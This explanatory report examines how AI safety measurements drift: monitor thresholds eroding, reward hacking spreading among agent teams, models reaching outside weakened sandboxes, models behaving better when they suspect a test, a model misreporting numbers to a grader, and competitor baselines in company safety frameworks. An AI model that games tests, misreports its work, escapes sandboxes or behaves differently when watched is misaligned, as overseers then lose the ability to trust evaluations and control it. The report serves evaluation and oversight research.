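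Recent changes can hide too, even when the operator has correct labels. Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, studied groups of three language models that debate a question. Their method estimates each member's reliability from questions with known answers, then gives more weight to the reliable ones. In one test, two members turned hostile partway through the period that supplied the labelled questions. Stan and Napoletano measured how much the members' estimated error patterns differed from those of an honest period:

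| Share of the labelled data after the turn | Measured change |
|---|---|
| None (two honest halves compared) | 0.033 |
| 10% | 0.036 |
| 20% | 0.074 |
| 30% | 0.105 |
| 100% | 0.358 |

A change in behaviour that takes up less than about a tenth of the window is hard to distinguish from noise. For a monitor with a 30-day window, that would be the last three days. The fraction depends on the amount of data and the size of the change, so a subtler change could go undetected for longer. If the members changed only after the labelled period, the method relied on the wrong ones and was right 17% of the time, worse than the 37% of a simple majority vote. When a fifth of the data came from after the change, its accuracy rose to 45%. Refitting more often shortens the period of exposure but doesn't remove it.

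### Comparing an agent with its peers

An operator who runs many agents can compare each one with the others at the same moment. This accounts for changes that affect all of them, such as a new kind of task or a seasonal rush. It works well when one agent has a fault that the others don't share. But copies of the same model tend to share faults, and agents that read one another's work can also start to copy bad behaviour from it.

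In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to measure how easily this happens. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so only code that the instructions forbade could pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

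Agents often copied a cheat even after it had been caught. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Operators may therefore do better to remove flagged work from shared records than to mark it as rejected.

Cheating also spread without any sign of acceptance. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Agents saw the work of six neighbours. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds, but the share reached only 12% when planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

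These numbers are a serious problem for any monitor that judges each agent against the group. If a rule flags agents that cheat at more than three times the average rate, the limit is 6% when the average is 2% and 90% when the average is 30%. Once the average passes a third, the limit is above 100% and the rule can't flag any agent. If 94% of agents cheat, a monitor that looks for unusual behaviour will flag the honest ones.

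Stan and Napoletano saw this reversal in their debating groups. When two of the three members were hostile, a standard method for estimating reliability without labelled answers treated the hostile pair's view as the truth and was right 17.5% of the time. Flipping all its answers would have raised that to 82.5%, but without labels there was no way to tell that they needed flipping.

Cheating doesn't always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the large networks, no agent cheated on a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test, so the rates in ordinary work may be quite different. Even so, an operator can't assume that a fleet of agents will stay honest enough to serve as a reference point.

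### Anchors for a moving threshold

Before each reset, the operator can check the new threshold directly by running a fixed set of recorded, known bad cases through the monitor and counting how many it would catch. If the cases score like the bad actions in the 5% example, the count falls from all of them to a fifth, even though the alarm rate looks normal. Because the cases are recordings, the agent can't notice the test and behave better during it. The set goes out of date as new kinds of misbehaviour appear. Operators can add new cases but should report results for the original ones separately, so that easy additions don't hide a decline.

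The harmless data used to calibrate an alarm also needs protection. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which tests alarms for long conversations, sets its thresholds only on conversations without drift, never on the ones it checks for drift.

Operators can also run two thresholds together, a slow one that changes only at a scheduled review and a fast one that follows recent traffic. Helm and colleagues suggest combining different charts because one may detect a change that is too slow for another to detect. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that larger windows generally detect changes better but take longer to fill.

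Reviewers can use two thresholds without doing twice the work. In the 5% example, they could check the 100 actions above the fast threshold and only count the 595 above the slow one. The gap of 495 actions is itself a warning. A random sample of 20 actions from the gap would contain about 16 bad ones, enough to distinguish a real problem from a harmless change in traffic.

A log of every threshold change makes erosion visible. It should record the old and new values, the data behind the change, the results on the frozen set, the person who approved it and the model that produces the scores. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring system for search and recommendations, logs the model's identity for every run because a provider can replace the model without notice. It also compares each run with baselines from two periods. Wang's detector keeps a tamper-evident log, so any change to an earlier entry can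 be detected.

Software can tighten a threshold automatically, but a person should approve any loosening, and the agent should have no access to the threshold or its calibration data. Approval is a weak safeguard if the approver sees only the latest change, as NASA's normalization of deviance showed. The approver also needs to see how many known bad cases the monitor caught at its first threshold but now misses.

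## Comparing a new model with its predecessors on changing tests

Before releasing a model, developers run evaluations in which it answers set questions or acts in staged situations. They usually compare its scores with those of earlier models. This is simplest when every model takes the same test, but evaluators have to keep replacing their tests.

Tests change partly because models saturate them. Once models succeed at nearly everything in a test, evaluators can't use it to tell a good model from a better one. In June 2026 the independent evaluator METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. The results were consistent with Mythos 5 being roughly on the trend of earlier models. When METR (2026) assessed the next version, Mythos 5.1, in September, it relied mainly on background trends and on information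 from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own. A trend is a weak reference point for safety because it rises as models improve. If abilities double every few months, a model can be twice as capable as the last one and still be on trend.

Test questions also leak. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, spread through papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, where a model can find them during the test. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 recognized the test and decrypted its answers. New abilities also require new tests, because a set of questions for a chatbot can't measure whether an agent misuses passwords it finds.

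A saturated test is a particular problem when a safety threshold depends on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports a simulated covert influence campaign run by a version of the model without the usual safety training. That version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 placed Opus 5.5 between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on the same kind of test. The ranking is informative, but readers can infer little about the risk from Opus 5.5 being slightly less capable than a model whose result was inconclusive.

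Replacing a test solves these problems, but 60% on the new test can't be compared with 80% on the old one. Between two published scores, developers may also change the judge that marks the answers or the earlier model used for comparison, and the model may behave differently in response to signs that it is being tested.

### Which predecessor to compare with

In November 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

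The rate fell by 92% compared with Mythos 5 and by 0.2 percentage points compared with Opus 5.5. If each model went through about 1,700 scenarios once, the second difference amounts to three or four scenarios, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.6 points. The headline of Kovacs (2026), *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, fits the comparison with Mythos 5 but not the one with Opus 5.5.

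Anthropic's Siren test gives a model a routine task in a weakened sandbox and leaves something useful outside it, such as a file or a password. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report, Anthropic counts three things separately: trying to reach outside, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorization. In Anthropic's own account, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) write that recent Claude models reach outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases but go on to misbehave far less often than earlier models.

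On the last and most serious measure, the rate was 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2. So nearly all of the improvement over Mythos 5 was already present in Opus 5.5, which came out seven weeks before Mythos 5.2. Anthropic has not determined the cause, though its researchers think training on respecting boundaries may have helped.

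Comparing rates across the two sets of figures can also be misleading. Mythos 5 has a rate of 39% in the first set and 25.8% in the second, probably because the first counts any use of outside resources and the second counts only unjustified use, although the scenarios may have differed too. *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) compares 25.8% with 0.6–1.6%, both from the second set. Comparing 39% with 1.6% instead would suggest a 24-fold improvement, whereas the improvement is about 13-fold within the first set and at least 16-fold within the second.

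Test results depend on the instructions as much as on the measure. When Anthropic described the sandbox and its rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task, models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. With two further safeguards added, the rate of unjustified use was zero for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. A developer who tested the old model without this description and the new one with it could report a large improvement even if the models were identical.

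Anthropic sometimes reports comparisons that don't favour its new model. Its card for Mythos 5.1 calls the model a slight regression from Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour and an improvement over Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. The comparison with Mythos 5 is useful to a customer replacing that model, but someone asking whether safety training is keeping up should look at the best earlier result.

Comparing each model only with its most recent predecessor makes it easy for small declines to add up unnoticed. The same card reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. The card for Opus 5.5 describes its safety results as broadly comparable to those of Opus 5, with a slightly lower rate of harmless responses to such requests. Two small declines don't establish a trend, but also reporting results for the first and best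 models in the series would show whether one develops.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises this worry about dangerous abilities. In a biology exercise, graders estimated how long it would take to reproduce the participants' work without the model. The estimate was 15 working days for Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz comments that "the frog continues to boil". The post agrees that the model had probably not crossed Anthropic's next threshold, but asks what number would have triggered it.

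### Linking an old test to a new one

Exam boards, which have to compare pupils who sat different papers, use a method called linking. They carry some questions over from the old version to the new one, and use the results on these common questions to estimate how much harder the rest has become. A simple version, the Rasch model, assumes that the chance p of a right answer depends only on the candidate's ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

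$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\theta-b$$

Suppose model A scored 80% on an old test. The new test has 1,000 questions, 200 of them from the old one. A later model, B, gets 600 right: 180 of the common questions and 420 of the 800 new ones. Model A got 160 of the common questions right and never saw the others. Treating the questions within each group as equally hard, the calculation goes like this:

1. On the common questions, A's log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and B's are ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. B is ahead by 0.81.
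2. On the new questions, B's log-odds are ln(0.525/0.475), or 0.10. The new questions are therefore harder than the common ones by 2.10.
3. A's log-odds on the new questions should be 1.39 − 2.10, or −0.71, which means about 33% right.
4. With its 160 common questions, A would have scored about 42% on the new test.

B's 60% is therefore better than the estimated 42%, even though the published score has dropped from 80%. If the test were a tenth of this size, the whole estimate would depend on two common questions.

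Now suppose that 100 of the common questions leaked before B's training. B got all 100 of those right but only 80 of the other 100, the same number as A. If the evaluator links the tests through only the questions that didn't leak, A's estimated score on the new questions rises from 33% to 52.5%, the same as B's, so B's apparent improvement came entirely from the leak.

Exam boards look for such drift by checking whether any common question has become much easier or harder relative to the others, and they drop the ones that have. This works when only some of the questions leak. If all 200 had leaked, none would stand out, and the leak would look like an increase in ability.

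AI evaluators can do a better check by giving the new test to an old model, which is frozen and so has learned nothing in the meantime. If model A gets about 33% of the new questions right, the link holds, but if it gets 52%, the common questions have probably leaked. This check only works if the old model is still available and the evaluator gives it the same tools and time as the new one. Linking also assumes that all the questions draw on one ability. A model that is better at maths may be no better at using a web browser, so evaluators can't use results on old maths questions to infer how an earlier model would have done on new browser tasks.

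The same approach works for misbehaviour. After Mythos 5 took harmful actions during a cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic built a simulated replica of that scenario and ran Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 through it. This holds the situation constant, but later models may recognize a well-known incident from their training data.

For tests with human participants, which can take months, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a statistical link. They want to measure how much a model improves people's performance on harmful tasks, using safe stand-in tasks. Data from older models would show how this improvement varies with ordinary benchmark scores:

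$$U\sim\beta_1 BM_1+\beta_2 BM_2+\cdots+\beta_n BM_n$$

U is people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it, each BM is a benchmark score, and the β coefficients come from the earlier studies. Researchers use a new model's benchmark scores to forecast U, and run another human trial as a spot check or when the forecast passes a set limit. The spot checks are essential because if developers start training models to do well on those benchmarks, the scores can rise without any change in U, making the old coefficients wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that companies use different tasks, criteria and reporting practices, so their studies can't be compared even before anyone updates a test.

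### Human working time as a common scale

METR's time horizon uses a unit that exists outside the test: the time a skilled person needs to do a task. A model's horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026) reported in November that the horizon on its largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. On METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached up to 27 hours.

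Human time can connect these figures even without common questions, provided that a ten-hour task in the new set is about as hard for a model as a ten-hour task in the old one. To find a horizon h, an evaluator can fit a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}$$

A model has a 50% chance of completing a task when the task's length, t, equals the model's horizon, h, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the longest tasks in a set take eight hours and a model completes 80% of them. Its horizon is 32 hours if k is 1 and about 81 hours if k is 0.6. Results on the eight-hour tasks alone can't show which value of k is right, so the evaluator needs longer tasks to avoid extrapolating far beyond the data.

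The unit can also drift. If the people who timed the new tasks took 1.5 times as long as the earlier group would have, every horizon on the new tasks would be 1.5 times too long. At one doubling per 3.6 months, this would look like about two months of extra progress. A change in the kind of task has a similar effect. Models often do best on tasks whose answers a program can check, so a larger share of these tasks could lengthen the horizon without any change in ability. Running several older models on both sets would reveal either problem, because each model's horizon should be the same on both.

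### Questions chosen because models fail them

Evaluators can also refresh a test by collecting questions that current models get wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026), a Google test published in November, has 544 questions that are easy for people and build on ones that some model had already failed. Even so, the five best of 18 models got 96–98% right on a single try.

Building a test from questions that a model failed distorts comparisons over time. Suppose a model gets any question right 95% of the time, and its errors are random. Out of 10,000 questions, it fails about 500. If an evaluator makes a test from those 500 and runs the same model again, its score rises from 0% to about 95%, although the model hasn't changed. Errors that repeat cause a different bias. If models A and B each consistently fail a tenth of the questions, and their failures are unrelated, A scores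 0% on a test made from its own failures, while B scores about 90%. A later model can therefore look much better than its predecessor only because the test was made from the predecessor's failures. Drawing on the failures of many models, or writing new variants of the failed questions, reduces the distortion. To remove it, evaluators can leave the models used for selection out of the comparison, or also test every model on a random sample of questions.

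Kelly and colleagues made their test harder without changing its subject by requiring models to answer correctly and consistently over repeated tries and close variants of a question. The top five models then averaged 86%. They argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance but not its worst. The stricter score depends on the number of tries. If errors are random, a model with a 97% chance of being right on each try has a 91% chance of being right three times in a row and a 74% chance of being right ten times in a row. Scores from different years are therefore comparable only if the tests used the same number of tries.

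### Replacing the opponent or the judge

Some tests report how often a judge prefers a model's replies to those of a reference model. Once most models beat the reference, developers replace it with a stronger one. In the AlpacaEval chat test, developers replaced OpenAI's text-davinci-003 with GPT-4 Turbo and changed the judge at the same time. The original GPT-4's win rate fell from about 95% to about 24%. The model had not changed, so the whole drop came from the changes to the test.

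A model that has played both the old and new opponents can link the two scales. GPT-4's log-odds of winning fell from 2.9 against the old opponent to −1.2 against the new one, so other models' old results might be about 4.1 too high for the new scale. But GPT-4's old win rate was near 95%, where a tiny difference in win rate means a large difference in log-odds. The new judge may also rate a different style of reply more highly, which would shift each model's result by a different amount.

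Changing the judge can reverse the reported trend in misbehaviour. Suppose the old judge, usually another language model, catches 60% of bad behaviour and the new one catches 90%, with no false alarms from either. If the true rate is 10% in the old model and 8% in the new one, and the developer changes judges between them, the reported rate rises from 6% to 7.2%. This is the easiest change to correct, because the developer can have the new judge mark the old model's saved transcripts. The reported rate then falls from 9% to 7.2%.

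Keeping the same judge doesn't guarantee a constant standard, since newer models may be better at misleading it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, LessWrong, 2026) describes a near miss. Fable 5.2 rarely cheated on a set of tasks where cheating was tempting. This rarity, together with the model's explanations of its work, made the few runs that the automatic grader had flagged look like false alarms. A closer look showed that the grader was right, because the numbers the model claimed to use differed slightly but materially from those in its code. If peralice had changed the grader to accept those explanations, the model's false account would have become part of the standard for judging later models.

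### When models suspect a test

Even with the same questions, judge and predecessor, a new model may behave well because it realizes that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), a government body, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The effect on a measured rate is simple to write down. If a model suspects a test in a share q of cases, and misbehaves at a rate m₁ when it does and m₀ when it doesn't, an evaluator will measure

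$$m=q\,m_1+(1-q)\,m_0$$

Suppose m₁ is 1% and m₀ is 10% for every model in a series. If q grows from 30% to 96%, the measured rate falls from 7.3% to about 1.4%. This appears to be an improvement of about four-fifths, but the models behave no differently when they suspect nothing. Even if m₀ doubled to 20%, the measured rate with q at 96% would be only about 1.8%.

Looking only at the unsuspecting cases gives limited evidence. In 1,000 runs with q at 96%, 40 would be unsuspecting. Even if none of those 40 showed misbehaviour, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate would be about 7%. These runs are also unlikely to be typical, since something about them failed to arouse suspicion.

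How much the suspicion matters depends on the gap between m₁ and m₀, which researchers can measure by changing what a model believes. In a tempting task, peralice added one line at the start of the prompt to tell the model that it was in a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour:

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

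The newer model cheated 40% less often than the older one without the line, and 87% less often with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. They are relevant to Mythos 5.2 because Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

OpenAI's results point the other way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them the correct objective of the test or an incorrect one moved success rates substantially in opposite directions. The two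 studies may agree more than they seem to, because peralice's line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. If m₁ is higher than m₀, as OpenAI's results suggest for some models, growing suspicion would hide an improvement instead of creating a false one.

Anthropic's measurements give a rough way to ask whether suspicion explains the fall in the Siren results. In its behavioural audits, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge scores whether awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects the shares of transcripts in which it did:

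| Model | System card or launch | Unjustified use in Siren | Awareness shaped a choice in audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 12.7% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 0.6–1.6% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | 0.6–1.6% | 43% |

The large fall in misuse came between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, when the awareness score hardly moved. This is evidence against the improvement being mostly better test recognition, but it isn't decisive, because the audits and Siren are different tests and a model can respond more strongly to the same amount of suspicion. The comparison of Mythos 5.2 with Opus 5.5 is harder to trust because misuse stayed about level while awareness rose. An evaluator would see that result if behaviour had not changed, but also if it had become somewhat worse and the model's suspicion had hidden the change.

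Figures for awareness itself are also comparable only when they come from the same method. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural suite. This 29% and the later figures of 43% and 96% don't establish a trend, because the 29% and 96% count cases in which a model considered the possibility, in different tests by different organizations, while the 43% counts cases in which awareness affected what the model did.

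cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how often awareness occurs but offers little estimate of its effect, in size or even direction. Evaluators could supply one by running every new model, and at least one old one, through the same scenarios with and without cues that suggest a test, and publishing both rates. OpenAI has begun tracking the gap between tests and real use directly. That needs comparable real situations, which are scarce for the gravest kinds of misbehaviour.

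Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) cites experience with earlier Anthropic models as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in current ones. It also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. If earlier models did well partly because they recognized that they were being tested, their good record is weaker evidence about their successors.

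## Judging a model's risk against models already released

When deciding whether to release a model, a developer has to consider test scores and also judge how much harm the model could do and whether that is acceptable. Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, while marginal risk is the risk it adds relative to a chosen baseline. Suppose a terrorist group would have a 3% chance of making a working biological weapon with a new model, a 2.5% chance with a rival developer's model, and a 0.5% chance without any AI. The new model's marginal risk would be 0.5 percentage points relative to the rival's model and 2.5 points relative to no AI.

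Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, describe several baselines. A developer can compare its model with:

- what people can do without any AI model
- the AI available at a fixed date, such as 2023
- its own previous model, or an earlier one accepted as safe, as under the EU's Code of Practice
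- a competitor's model

### The case for marginal risk

Marginal risk is usually easier to measure than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so developers have little data for estimating their absolute probability. They can, however, give a task to two groups of people, one with the model and one without, and compare how often each succeeds. If the model triples the success rate, it roughly triples the number of successful attacks, however many people try. But tripling a one-in-a-million risk matters much less than tripling a 1% risk, so developers can't judge whether a model is safe enough from the ratio alone.

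Other industries use marginal risk too. European transport regulators apply a principle called GAMAB, after its French initials, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the state of the art.

The argument for comparing with competitors is that a model's safeguards may achieve little if a rival model lacks them. Suppose anyone can download a free model that gives complete instructions for a weapon. If a second company's model refuses to give them, a determined attacker will use the free one, so the refusals prevent little harm but still turn away some legitimate researchers. Safeguards can also be expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring for its most capable training runs adds roughly 20% to the computing they need. A rival that skips such measures can train more cheaply and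 may win customers from the more careful company.

Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible approach in general, but object to using a competitor's model as the baseline. They note that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. GAMAB also compares a new system with the state of the art, whereas a company that lowers its safeguards to match a careless rival compares itself with the worst performer.

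### Ten releases that each add little

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, define a pre-AI baseline as one that leaves out modern AI, for instance by assuming only 2023 technology, and a post-AI baseline as one that includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which type they use. They warn that with post-AI baselines, each model can seem to add an acceptable amount of risk while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

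Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 0.1% without AI. Five companies take turns releasing models, two each. Their shared rule lets a new model add up to 0.2 percentage points to the risk from the most dangerous model already available, and every model adds the full amount. After ten releases, the yearly chance is 2.1%, or 21 times what it was. Over a decade at that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 19%, compared with about 1% without AI.

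The sixth release is the first company's second model, and it brings the yearly chance to 1.3%. Its marginal risk depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Yearly risk in the baseline | Marginal risk of the sixth model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.1% | 1.2 points |
| AI at a fixed date, when two models were out | 0.5% | 0.8 points |
| The company's own previous model | 0.3% | 1.0 points |
| The most dangerous competitor's model | 1.1% | 0.2 points |

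The model meets the 0.2-point limit only in the last row. With the no-AI baseline, the same limit would have blocked every release after the first, which helps explain why companies resist a strict pre-AI rule.

Differences in risk add up exactly, unlike the KL divergences of successive training rounds. If R₀ is the risk without AI and R_k the risk after k releases, then

$$R_{10}-R_0=\sum_{k=1}^{10}\,(R_k-R_{k-1})$$

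A running total would therefore show the whole increase of 2.0 points. But each company in the example is responsible for only 0.4 points, and none has to add up the others' shares. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which type of baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, gave a similar warning in June 2025. It described "risk creep", in which many models each add a small risk that stays below the limit for a single model, and the increases compound. It added that an irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model. But it also said that a standard fixed at one date could hold careful developers back while others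 went ahead with weaker safeguards. The Forum left open the choice between a moving and a fixed baseline. One option it mentioned was for developers to commit to safeguards at least as strict as the current norm, and to share enough information about them for others to do the same.

### Competitor clauses in company frameworks

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which set out how they will recognize dangerous abilities in their models and what safeguards those abilities require. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the frameworks refer, explicitly or by implication, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. The table gives the versions they examined:

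| Company | Version | Comparison with other models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | May lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | May adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | May change security levels for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
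| Meta | February 2025 | Treats a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without it |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to current tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

Amazon's wording illustrates the inconsistency that Alaga and Chen describe, because it leaves open whether "existing tools" include other AI models.

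Anthropic later broadened its clause. Its first policy, in September 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the clause to any case in which another developer's weaker safeguards posed a serious risk to the world, reasoning that it would then add little to the risk itself. If it used the clause, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

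Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, OpenAI by default does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. A competitor clause, which OpenAI's first framework from December 2023 lacked, lets OpenAI loosen this rule if another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must then announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

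The last condition still allows a large drop in protection. If a rival's safeguards stop 50% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 99%, OpenAI could go down to 51% and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and it is the hardest to check.

Google DeepMind partly retreated from its clause in September 2025, when it removed a line from February saying that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. But it also changed the basis for adjusting security. The earlier version, as the Frontier Model Forum quoted it, referred to widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The September version uses public models with weaker security as the comparison, whether or not they have caused harm.

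Meta's test has a logical gap. A model meets its critical threshold only if it "uniquely" enables a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe would not occur without that model. If two companies release equally dangerous models, either one could enable the catastrophe without the other, so neither is critical. Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law. In their example, a worker spends time in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully argue that the worker would have become ill anyway. Some courts would still hold every owner liable, and Williams and colleagues think courts could apply the same reasoning to AI companies.

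Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023, because the framework no longer fits the systems the company is building. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying the existing framework on September 1, when it designated Astra its first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability.

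### What a company would have to establish

To use a competitor clause responsibly, a company would have to establish three things:

1. **The other model has passed the capability threshold.** This is hard even for a company's own models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, the company may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or hard to compare with its own.
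2. **The other model lacks equivalent safeguards.** Developers keep some safeguards confidential, and some leave no visible trace in a model's replies. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods.
3. **Lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk.** The company has to decide what counts as meaningful, and work out which safeguards it can weaken, and by how much, without exceeding that amount.

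A company that is 80% sure of each of the three conclusions would be only about 51% sure of all three, if the errors are independent. Overestimating a rival's capability or underestimating its safeguards gives the company a reason to weaken its own safeguards. Competitive pressure also favors weaker safeguards, because they are cheaper.

A company's mistaken judgement about a competitor can also become true because the company acts on it. Suppose company A wrongly concludes that company B has weak safeguards, and lowers its own. B can then correctly conclude that A has weak safeguards, and lower its own too. B's safeguards are now weak, as A believed, so nobody checking the current state of the market would find A's original error.

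Williams and colleagues expect standards to erode in one of two ways, even if every assessment is accurate. One company could abandon its safeguards and others could quickly follow. Or companies could make a series of small reductions, each justifiable on its own, that add up unnoticed.

### Harm that grows with the number of users

The competitor argument depends on the assumption that once one dangerous model is available, a second adds almost no risk. For misuse, whether this is true depends on whether attackers know about the first model and can easily switch to it. Suppose 100 groups want to build a weapon. Sixty find and use an obscure model without safeguards, which gives each a 5% chance of success. The other 40 use a famous model of equal ability, whose safeguards limit their chance to 1%. The expected number of successes is 60 × 0.05 + 40 × 0.01, or 3.4. If the famous model's developer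 removes its safeguards because the obscure model has none, all 100 groups have a 5% chance and the expected number rises to 5, an increase of almost half.

Attackers may also combine models. Two models with different strengths can enable more harm together than either could alone, so a second unprotected model can add risk even if every attacker already has the first.

For accidents, the argument fails more clearly, because harm grows with the number of people exposed. Suppose one company handles 100 million conversations a day, and its model gives seriously harmful health advice in one conversation out of a million. A larger company handles 400 million a day, but has better safeguards and a rate of one in ten million. Together they cause 140 harmful conversations a day. If the larger company lowers its safeguards to the smaller one's level, the total more than triples to 500, even though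 no model is worse than the worst one already on the market. Williams and colleagues list bad health advice, help with suicide attempts and the mental health effects sometimes called "AI psychosis" among the risks that may grow in this way.

The risk of losing control also depends on the number of models. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%. With ten such models, it is 9.6%. The chances may not be independent, and Williams and colleagues worry that escaped models could make one another more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code and strategies.

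The argument works best for a harm that needs only one source. If every attacker can easily get a recipe from one model, a second model that gives the same recipe adds little risk. Frameworks that apply one clause to every kind of risk extend this reasoning to cases where it doesn't hold.

### Anthropic's rules since February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the company's approach as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 replaced it in February 2026 and removed this language. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still listed version 3.4, in effect since July 8, as the latest when it updated its policy page on December 2, 2026.

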